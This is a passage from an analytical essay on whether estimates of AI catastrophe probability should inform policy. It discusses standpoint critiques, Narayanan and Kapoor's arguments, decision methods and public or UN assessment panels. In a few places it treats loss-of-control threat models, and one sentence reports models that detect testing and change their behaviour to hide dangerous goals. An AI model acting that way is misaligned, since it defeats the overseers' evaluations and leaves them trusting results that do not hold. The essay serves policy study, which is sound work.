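A standpoint theorist would want to know what subject Musk's claim covers before granting it. Parents may well know more than other people about how children use chatbots, but they have no evident advantage in judging whether a training method will work. Musk doesn't say which part of Askell's job requires having a child.

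The theorist would also ask what about parenthood produces the knowledge. For Hartsock it was the daily work of looking after children. Sara Ruddick argued in *Maternal Thinking* (1989) that this work teaches people to protect fragile lives and could support a politics of peace. This is probably the closest feminist philosophy comes to Musk's point, but what mattered to Ruddick was the work itself, which she insisted men could do too. Having 14 children is weak evidence of how much of that work a person has done.

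Parents as such are not subordinate to people without children. Musk is also among the richest men in the world and owns a company that competes with Anthropic. Harding would want him to examine what he hopes to gain. The Decoder's *Elon Musk proposed his children should inherit control of human-like AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that he once suggested his children should take control of artificial general intelligence. If that is true, his stake in the future is unusually specific, but OpenAI is a rival that Musk has sued, so its account needs as much caution as his.

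Finally, Musk says that nobody can understand his point without having a child. Harding and Wylie make no such claim about women or the poor. Musk's claim is much closer to the hoaxers' description of standpoint theory, in which some knowledge is available only to one kind of person and everyone else has to take it on trust.

A researcher could test a more modest version of the claim by comparing the accuracy of forecasters with and without children who are similar in age and profession. The result isn't obvious, since parenthood might make people more alert to danger or more determined to believe that things will turn out well. If parents did forecast some questions better, such as how schools and families will respond to AI, there would be good reason to consult them on those questions. If their advantage came from the work of care, there would be just as much reason to consult a nursery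 worker with no children of her own.

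## Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the probabilities in policy

Moore and Musk both judged opinions about AI by the kind of person who held them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, criticized estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe on grounds that would apply no matter who made them. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in July 2024 in the newsletter they now call AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments relying on such forecasts, but not to people making them as an academic exercise or companies using them for their own decisions.

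Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a stricter standard because governments can force people to do things. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who stops companies from releasing their models openly therefore owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited from them. If two people announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, anybody would ask for their evidence, and a citizen may ask the same of a minister. Narayanan and Kapoor find only three ways a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic: counting past cases, calculating from a theory and relying on judgement.

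### Counting past cases

A forecaster needs a reference class to count past cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no reference class is ever clearly correct. The problem is worse for some events than others. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 per cent depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, yet forecasters could count it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is far more unusual than that. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

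Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the choice matters. If something has happened *k* times in *n* cases, the rule gives (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the probability that it will happen in the next case.

| What AI is compared with | Cases that ended in extinction | Probability by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 major technologies | 0 of 100 | 1% |
| 8 technologies that could kill millions | 0 of 8 | 10% |
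| 4 other kinds of human that met *Homo sapiens* | 4 of 4 | 83% |

The totals of 100 and 8 are invented, and nobody knows how much our species contributed to the extinction of the other human species. But a sensible person might make any of the three comparisons, and the arithmetic can't determine which is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasts of AI catastrophe have too little basis, though they allow that this could change. They don't rule out probabilities for events that have never happened, and they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people can give probabilities for events such as a Mars landing before 2050. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, found two speakers who went further, arguing that a valid probability requires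 earlier occurrences and known mechanisms. That would rule out a probability for anything that had never happened before.

The absence of past cases is not a reliable reason for reassurance either. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human extinction has a base rate of zero and that estimates should start there. Taken literally, this can't work, because a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Also, anyone alive to count past human extinctions will find none, however dangerous the past was.

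### Calculating from a theory

A good theory lets astronomers estimate the probability of an asteroid wiping out a civilisation, even though nobody has ever seen this happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide.

With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how governments will behave, and no comparable equations exist for either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a brain. Even if they are right, the estimate doesn't show whether people would lose control of such an AI.

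More recent attempts have the same difficulty. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses an economic model that divides the probability into four components, but calls choosing values for them "a daunting task" and reports that no expert estimates seem to exist. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, 2026) starts from four ways humanity might survive: scientists fail to make AI extremely powerful, governments ban it, its goals stop it from destroying us, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. A catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent. If each chance is 90 per cent, it is about 66 per cent.

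This structure helps two people find out which survival story they disagree about. But the inputs are still judgements, and multiplying them can turn moderate differences into a tenfold difference in the result.

### Relying on judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that in the 2022 tournament the AI experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile one. They read the participants' explanations and found hardly any quantitative models. Participants suggested that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone. Hinton, whose own figure is among the most quoted, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's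 how AI could kill us all* (2026).

In many fields, we trust forecasters who can't explain their predictions if they have often been right. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record doesn't justify the same trust in forecasts of human extinction. Someone who is good at predicting elections hasn't shown any skill at predicting alien landings, and an extinction would come too late to show whose forecasts were right. They add that forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks lose very little under ordinary scoring rules.

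Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives a figure below 1 per cent, so F is the better forecaster. Under a standard scoring rule, though, they calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that F would score better. The two differ only on the rarest events, and only slightly, while luck affects their scores much more.

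That overstates the difficulty, because in their example F and G forecast different events and so have different luck. If they forecast the same events, their luck on ordinary questions cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. If every event has a probability below 1 per cent, roughly a thousand are enough. An organiser could identify people who exaggerate small risks by asking about many unlikely events, such as bank failures and dam collapses. But this would not solve the problem about aliens, because a person could be superb at forecasting dam collapses and have no idea what a superintelligent machine would do.

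### If the forecasters were a cross-section of humanity

Suppose 10,000 people, chosen by lot from the whole world, were paid to study and debate AI for a year, and their average probability of extinction was 8 per cent. The objection that the estimate came from Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area would not apply.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would still apply. The panel would have no more past cases to count than Ord had, and no theory or relevant record. A minister who asked why the answer was 8 per cent rather than 0.8 per cent would get no better explanation than before. The panel also wouldn't satisfy their democratic principle, which concerns reasons rather than numbers of supporters and so prevents a liberal state from imposing a religion just because most people believe in it.

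The part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay about who the forecasters are would no longer apply. They suspect that estimates run too high because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who already fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also think a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. But they make this argument only after their main one, to explain why averaging many estimates won't help.

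The standpoint critic, by contrast, could not correctly object that this panel's forecasters come from a narrow range of social positions. Haraway would say that its members still see from particular positions, but that alone does not disqualify an estimate. Harding would want to know who wrote the question. If the panel wrote it, the critic would have little reason left to reject the 8 per cent estimate.

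The standpoint argument on its own therefore supports widening participation in making the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports rejecting the estimates, at least for governments, because it gives a reason to think that no amount of wider participation would make them good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor still have to show that governments would decide at least as well without the estimates.

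The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes both kinds of complaint in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She thinks predictions vary so much because "we are clueless", and that the people who carry most of the risk don't make the decisions. The second complaint is a reason to give those people a say even if nobody could estimate the risk.

### Which way the estimates err

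If Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is right, a forecast of 10 per cent might be far too high or far too low. If the standpoint argument is also right, the forecasters' errors should lean in one direction, because people with similar lives should make similar mistakes. That can make the numbers more useful, since policymakers can correct for a known bias. A minister who thinks the forecasters' background has doubled the odds they give can halve them, which turns 10 per cent into about 5.

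The prediction is that forecasters overestimate the dangers their community talks about most and underestimate those it rarely encounters. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, suggest that forecasters may neglect the danger that human rights violations could weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a serious threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as AI with bad goals, but admit that showing a bias against it would still take research.

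The two errors push the total in opposite directions, so the critic can't simply say that p(doom) is too high. The evidence so far doesn't favour that view either. Both groups in the tournament underestimated how fast AI would progress, whereas people who exaggerate what AI can do would be more likely to overestimate it.

Even a perfectly representative panel would make some of the same errors. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones. That tendency presumably applies to welfare claimants as much as to computer scientists.

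The scoring rules can also raise an estimate. Consider a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 10 per cent. The rules reward her for reporting the average, about 3.4 per cent, although she thinks the risk is probably 0.1 per cent or less.

### What they would have governments do

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' probability estimates, and should demand an explanation of the method and evidence behind any other forecast. They thought forecasts of AI's abilities or its effect on jobs could be useful, because such events are neither unique nor rare. They told governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

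They filled in the details in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that governments should prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They offer four groups of policies:

- protecting institutions such as the free press;
- building up technical expertise in government, funding research on risks and requiring developers to be more open;
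- early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
- promoting competition and the open release of models.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the first three to help whatever happens. They admit that the last could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but recommend pursuing it cautiously for now.

The same essay distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already fixed, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, by contrast, mostly reflects a future that isn't yet determined, and more observation won't remove that uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if research could show that it is really zero, and they put AI systems that turn catastrophically against their makers in that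 category.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects the idea that one can separate out speculative risks and give them lower priority. The asteroid example supports the group's view, because the 2 per cent estimate was speculative in this sense and astronomers responded by taking more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty about AI, so the dispute is over what to do before the results come in.

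In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that didn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these it does, the more justification they think it needs. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders better, which would help against bioweapons whether or not the maker had used AI. They concede that governments have so far done little to build resilience, which is awkward for a policy meant to replace restrictions.

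Breakthrough Journal, in its recent criticism of p(doom), also argues that extinction is the wrong test. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions or billions of people.

### Does every decision imply a probability?

The most common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid these probabilities, because its decisions imply them. Suppose it refuses to spend £1 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent a £1 trillion loss. By the simplest calculation, it is acting as though the loss had a probability below 0.1 per cent. If it then spends £5 billion on another measure that would also certainly prevent it, it is acting as though the probability were above 0.5 per cent. If officials had written a number down, they would have noticed the contradiction.

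The reply is only partly right. People's choices imply a probability only if they are consistent with one, and often they aren't. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that black is less likely than red, and the second implies that it is more likely. These people are avoiding bets with unknown odds, which seems reasonable, so their choices don't reveal a hidden probability. A government may also refuse a measure because it violates somebody's rights, whatever the risk.

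Still, the reply exposes a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. They say nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, yet they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. A reader of the 2024 essay commented that uncertainty applies in both directions, and that governments should also check whether a policy would help if the risk were high.

Their advice to promote open models is an even clearer example. It makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely or governments would have time to change course. This assumption may be reasonable, but it is an unstated judgement of probability.

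Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that restricting people's freedom requires justification and leaving them alone doesn't. That is a respectable moral position and might settle what a government should do, but it isn't evidence that leaving people alone is safe.

### Vague words and short-range records

Forecasters also defend numerical probabilities by pointing out that words can hide disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

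Narayanan and Kapoor think that numbers can mislead just as badly. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. They say this is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which puts their own limit near 0.015 per cent. But the example also supports the forecasters, because if Khan had only said that she was optimistic, nobody would have discovered how differently she used the word. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement for being blunt. It gave extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war, and people who disagree greatly about the probability could all sign it.

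*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single probability can be informative when its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and definition of the outcome are clear, but can otherwise hide the differences between estimates. Judging probabilities by this standard is better than rejecting or trusting them all.

The remaining reply is that forecasters have a track record on shorter-term questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this as a reason to trust forecasts of milestones, provided the milestones are meaningful. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it was not very informative, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

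*Red teaming existential risk from AI* says forecasts may be reasonable a year ahead, and perhaps five, but longer ones are almost useless for policy. The tournament's results fit this, because superforecasters' and experts' short-range scores didn't clearly differ and so couldn't show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

### Choosing without a single probability

In robust decision-making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term planning, analysts start with the policies, ask in which futures each would do badly, and look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them. A commenter on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, recommends this kind of method as the proper alternative to putting explicit probabilities into decisions.

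Suppose a catastrophe would cost £1,000 billion and a government has three options. It can do nothing, spend £2 billion on resilience to remove 30 per cent of the risk, or license all powerful AI models at a cost of £30 billion to remove 60 per cent. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe without action, the expected costs in billions of pounds are 1,000*p*, 2 + 700*p* and 30 + 400*p*.

| Policy | Cost if *p* is 0.1% | Cost if *p* is 1% | Cost if *p* is 10% | Largest regret |
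|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 100 | 30 |
| Resilience | 2.7 | 9 | 72 | 2 |
| Licensing | 30.4 | 34 | 70 | 29.4 |

A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy at the same probability. At 10 per cent, for example, resilience costs 72 and licensing 70, so resilience has a regret of 2. A government that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible will choose resilience.

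Resilience is the best option for any probability between about 0.7 and 9.3 per cent. Some philosophers hold that a person with little evidence should have a range of credences instead of a single credence. An official whose range ran from 1 to 9 per cent could choose resilience without deciding which figure was right. If her range ran from 0.1 to 10 per cent, she would need a further rule, such as minimising regret, and choosing that rule means deciding how cautious to be.

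The choice also depends on the range of estimates. If the government takes Bengio's 20 per cent seriously, resilience would cost £142 billion and licensing £110 billion. The largest regret for resilience is then £32 billion, and licensing narrowly becomes the better choice. People using this method would therefore still have to argue about whose estimates count, but mainly at the ends of the range, where one person with a good reason for a higher or lower figure can change the decision. A wider mix of people could help even if none of them could give a reliable probability.

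The method also can't determine how bad a catastrophe would be. If the loss were a thousand times larger, which is plausible for human extinction, licensing would be a better policy than resilience at any probability above about 0.009 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor, however, suspect that restrictions make catastrophe more likely. If licensing raised the risk by a tenth instead of cutting it, licensing would be the worst of the three policies whatever the probability of catastrophe. Research into the effects of licensing might therefore be more useful to this government than another survey of p(doom).

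### AlgorithmWatch's use of the argument

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, Loi and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound method behind them. They accuse longtermists of "false precision", because the numbers mask ignorance about the future, and of an "illusion of neutrality", because a calculation leaves out whatever is hard to count. For example, there is no obvious number for a violation of someone's dignity that could be weighed against trillions of future lives. This is close to Haraway's complaint about the god trick, though they don't cite her.

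Their case is weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor's where they say that expected utility theory ideally works with frequencies observed in repeated trials, such as coin flips. Subjective Bayesians developed a version of the theory for people who have no frequencies. A government that could use only frequencies would also have to ignore every estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

Loi and colleagues don't want to abandon quantitative methods. They would borrow forecasting techniques that take account of justice and autonomy, and they call for participatory governance that puts rights first. Their demand for wider participation is consistent with their argument for rejecting the probabilities, since they want people to help assess harms and make decisions rather than estimate the chance of extinction.

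Their main practical example is the fundamental rights impact assessment, a systematic comparison of the risks an AI system poses to people's rights. AlgorithmWatch is developing tools for these assessments that draw on varied groups of people and state the method's limits. These assessments suit a welfare system, because claimants can tell the assessors how it failed them. Nobody can give such evidence about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The paper offers little more for the uncertain future than a call for "robust guardrails".

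## Public panels and international bodies that judge AI risk

Loi and colleagues want more kinds of people to help assess the harms of AI, and Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to judge policies on existential risk. Since 2023 a few organisations have tried to widen participation, so we can now look at what forecasters gain from it.

People who ask for wider participation often make two complaints at once. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that critics accuse researchers who worry about AI escaping control of being too similar in background to represent the rest of society, and suspect them of overlooking social considerations that other people would notice. The first complaint is about values, such as which futures count as catastrophes and what people would give up to avoid them, while the second is about knowledge, since the absent people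 may have seen things that would change estimates of the risk.

Values can change how probable a catastrophe must be before a precaution is worth taking, but only knowledge should change the estimate of that probability. Suppose officials think a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the burden of a precaution against it, and a citizens' panel persuades them that it would be 1,000 times as bad. The probability above which the precaution is worth taking falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI would then favour the precaution, although no forecaster had changed their estimate.

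An exercise's contribution depends on whether participants judged how likely a danger is or only how much it matters, and on whether their answers changed anything published. Harding would also ask whether participants could change the question they were asked.

### A thousand Americans rank their concerns

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit that designs ways for the public to influence technology, recruited 1,000 people in the United States for a two-week exercise. The sample matched the census for age, gender, income and region. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes OpenAI as a "committed audience", meaning the company had agreed to attend a discussion with participants, consider the results and respond to them.

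Participants finished a sentence about what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public. The website showed them two possible endings at a time, and they chose the one they preferred. They could also add their own endings for other participants to vote on. A score of 67 roughly means that an ending won two out of three comparisons. These are some of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 136 endings, in paraphrase.

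| What participants wanted to make sure of | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI systems, because relying on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| AI is used to help people and not to hurt them | 64 |
| People aren't getting too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
| AI models are regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
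| AI models are as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| Nobody regulates AI, and it runs wild | 20 |

The organisers sorted the endings into 15 groups and compared the average scores. Human oversight, public understanding and good governance scored highest. Misuse, such as disinformation and incitement to violence, was the highest-ranked specific danger.

The group called "Advanced AI", which included systems taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth, above discrimination, effects on jobs and inequality, and legal problems such as copyright. This is modest evidence against some critics' view that only a small, odd community worries about AI taking over. The group contained only ten endings, so a few badly worded ones could have moved its average.

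### Importance and likelihood

Nobody in the exercise gave a probability, and a ranking isn't enough to infer one. Two participants with very different values of p(doom) could cast the same vote, preferring an ending about disinformation to one about a machine takeover. One might think a takeover is practically impossible. The other might put the chance at 20 per cent but doubt that OpenAI could do anything about it, and so vote for a problem the company might fix.

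The ranking wasn't a forecast either, and it would have been a poor one. Concern that people would become too attached to chatbots ranked among the bottom five. Three years later, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) devoted a special passage to deaths that families blame on AI companions, including that of a 14-year-old boy. OpenAI had already said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Most experts missed this risk too, but the result is still a reason not to treat a list of what people care about as a list of what is likely to happen.

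Researchers can ask the public for forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its 2026 survey of AI timelines. Within a few years they will be able to check those forecasts against events, which they cannot do with a ranking.

### Who wrote the choices

The Collective Intelligence Project had thought hard about what might worry people, and it wrote 92 of the 136 endings. Participants wrote the other 44, including all five of the highest-scoring endings. If authorship had made no difference, there would have been about a 0.3 per cent chance of this. Those endings may have scored well partly because they were vague, since almost everybody agrees that AI should help people and not hurt them.

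Participants could add endings, which gave them some control over the agenda, but the organisers could remove endings. Besides nonsense and abuse, the organisers removed statements that they "could not action on", such as one participant's view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. This was an intelligible answer to the question of how to make AI safe, and some of the best-known AI safety researchers hold something close to it. Participants might have rated it badly, as they did the comparison with nuclear weapons, but they never had the chance to vote on it.

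Harding's worry about assumptions shared by a whole community fits this case well. The organisers disclosed their rule and gave an example, so any reader can object to it. Few surveys disclose this much. They also named their funders, including the Omidyar Network, which later helped pay for the United Nations panel's secretariat, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large supporter of work on existential risk.

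The answers changed the organisers' plans. The organisers had meant to find out which risks the public wanted evaluations (tests of how a model behaves) for. Participants cared more about who supervises the companies, and five of the six recommendations in the final document are not about evaluations.

OpenAI's published reply is much thinner. The company agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and otherwise mostly listed work it was already doing. Two months later it published its Preparedness Framework, which set out how it would track catastrophic risks in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, persuasion, and model autonomy. Overreliance was not among them, though OpenAI could fairly say it belonged in a different document.

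The most useful contribution to a forecast probably came from a conversation about the results between OpenAI staff and six participants, chosen from those who had volunteered. One compared ChatGPT to satellite navigation, which had stopped people memorising routes, and said she was falling into the same trap. Another feared that once AI made better decisions than people, governments and others would rely on it, and that this "will make us lose control over our life". He had described a way of losing control that doesn't require machines to rebel, which a score out of 100 could not have recorded.

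### OpenAI's survey on how its models should behave

According to Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide in 2025 about how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document describing how it intends the models to behave. The respondents broadly agreed with the document, and OpenAI used their answers in revising it.

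These participants had a clearer effect than those of 2023, because a company changed a published text after hearing from them. The survey drew on people's values, which is reasonable when the question is how a chatbot should talk to them. But the participants did not assess the risk of catastrophe. They commented on rules OpenAI had already drafted, and the survey gave them no way to object to one company writing the rules for everybody.

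### The United Nations panel

International bodies instead widen participation by choosing experts from more places. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its *Open Call for Candidates* asked for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, and allowed no more than two members from one nationality or one employer. According to the UN's FAQ on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them and that the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote.

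The panel has 19 women and 21 men. The UN reports elsewhere that 88 per cent of leading AI researchers are men, so women's share of the seats is about four times their share of leading researchers. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists each member's nationality but does not total them by region. Sorting the names into the UN's regional groups gives the following.

| UN regional group | Panel members | Approximate share of UN member states |
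|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 28% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 28% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 12% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 17% |
| Western Europe and others, including North America, Australia, Israel and Türkiye | 15 | 15% |

The Western group has more than twice its share of seats, but 25 of the 40 members come from elsewhere, so the panel draws on a much wider range of places than Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. Counting by nationality slightly overstates this range, since four of the eight African members hold university posts in Europe or North America. At least six members work for companies that develop or sell AI, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Táíwò would see this as an example of inclusion favouring people who already have access to powerful institutions. Collins might add that a Nigerian professor in Canada knows both places and can see what her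 colleagues take for granted.

In its first report, published in July 2026, the panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that as systems get more freedom to act, the risk of losing control of them "grows significantly". Neither the executive summary nor the findings give a probability for these outcomes. A disclaimer says that the text represents a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point.

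The panel was willing to use forecasts on other subjects. It cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters, whose median answer was that AI would add about 1.2 percentage points a year to American productivity by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly accept forecasts about jobs but reject forecasts of extinction.

A warning without numbers can hide how much panel members disagree. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20 per cent in 2023. Another member could think the chance is one in 10,000 and sign the same sentence, because "may" covers both. Sherman Kent's colleagues had the same problem with "serious possibility". Readers also can't tell which members doubted the warning, so no particular member has to defend it. Haraway objected to knowledge claims that no one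 can be held accountable for, and a consensus text by 40 people is closer to that than one named person's p(doom).

The panel's members wrote the report, so their views plainly shaped it. The panel was broad and still chose to warn about loss of control, which is slight evidence against the suggestion that only one subculture has this fear. The evidence is weaker because one of the panel's two leaders is among the best-known people who hold it.

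The panel has limited control over what it studies. It may choose topics for its briefs and set up working groups, but the General Assembly confined it to non-military uses of AI and barred it from prescribing policy. Its mandate therefore excludes autonomous weapons and AI systems that advise on nuclear launches. Even if these are the most likely routes to catastrophe, the most geographically varied group of AI experts yet assembled may not assess them.

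### The International AI Safety Report

The other, older international assessment was requested by the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Bengio chairs it as well. More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). An advisory panel included one representative each from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The experts had full discretion over the content.

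The published summary does not break those totals down by region or gender. The countries that signed the declaration at the summit that commissioned the series are a rough guide to its origins. Thirteen of the 28 belong to the UN's Western group, and three are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda).

The 2025 edition expresses uncertainty in another way, by describing how experts disagree. The Guardian's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* quotes its passage on loss of control: "Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", while others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so bad. Readers learn much more from this than from "may", because they can see roughly how far the experts disagree. But they don't learn how many experts hold each view, or whether those who find loss of control likely work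 in the same places. A minister would need to know both before deciding how far to move her own estimate.

The series has been limited to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks, since its interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The 2026 edition keeps that limit, and the UN panel also made such systems its main topic. This choice is sensible for people worried about what the most capable models will do next, but it leaves out most of the automated decision systems that welfare agencies, courts and employers have used on the public for years. The people with the longest experience of AI failing them know about the systems that were left out, and they had no part in choosing the scope.

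A government that reads both reports shouldn't count them as two independent opinions, because the same person chaired or co-chaired each and they draw on much of the same research.

### What people outside the laboratories know

Risk assessors have ignored useful local knowledge before. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, described an experiment in which scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers told the scientists that hill sheep are used to open ground and would lose condition in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists carried on, and later abandoned the experiment for that reason. The experiment depended on knowing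 how sheep respond to being penned, which the farmers could explain without any expertise in measuring caesium.

For AI, the equivalent is how safeguards and warnings work in places their designers don't know. The United Nations report gives an example from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in text telling patients what they received intravenously. A nurse who speaks Tigrinya would catch the error at once, but an engineer in California would see a fluent sentence. The report also notes that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may not detect fraud built around East African mobile-money services.

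This could change an estimate of catastrophe, because most such estimates assume that people will notice serious failures and act on them. Suppose a company catches 90 per cent of dangerous failures among its English-speaking users and 30 per cent among its other users, and that 60 per cent of the failures happen in the second group. It catches 54 per cent overall and misses 46 per cent. A team that had tested only in English would expect to miss 10 per cent, and a forecaster who used that figure as a factor in an estimate would get an answer 4.6 times too low.

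The figures are invented, and the argument works only for dangers that give warning through smaller failures. The UN panel also describes models that detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. The nurse has no advantage in judging whether a much more capable system would use that ability to hide a dangerous goal, and the researchers who study the question may have only a small one.

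An organiser who wants situated knowledge needs a different sample from one who wants the public's values. A representative sample suits questions about values, and 1,000 people give percentages accurate to about three points. But if one adult in 500 has ever fought an agency over an automated decision, that sample will contain about two of them, and their votes will barely affect the result. A roundtable of six would probably contain none. To draw on their knowledge, the organiser has to recruit them specifically.

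### Technical knowledge, framing and standpoints

The obvious objection to lay panels is that the members don't understand AI. In the 2023 exercise, one of the six participants who met OpenAI had thought he could teach a chatbot new traits by talking to it, and learned at the meeting that his conversations didn't normally alter the model. It would be strange to ask someone with that misconception to estimate the probability that a training method will fail.

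Some public panels have months to study a question. In 2016 and 2017, 99 Irish citizens, chosen to reflect the population, spent five weekends hearing evidence about abortion law from doctors, lawyers and campaigners. They recommended a much more liberal law, and two-thirds of voters agreed in the referendum that followed. The assembly took the medical facts from witnesses and decided what the country should allow. A panel on AI could likewise decide what counts as a catastrophe and how much freedom or growth to give up for safety. Expert witnesses would be less help with the probabilities, because their estimates would differ by a factor of a thousand.

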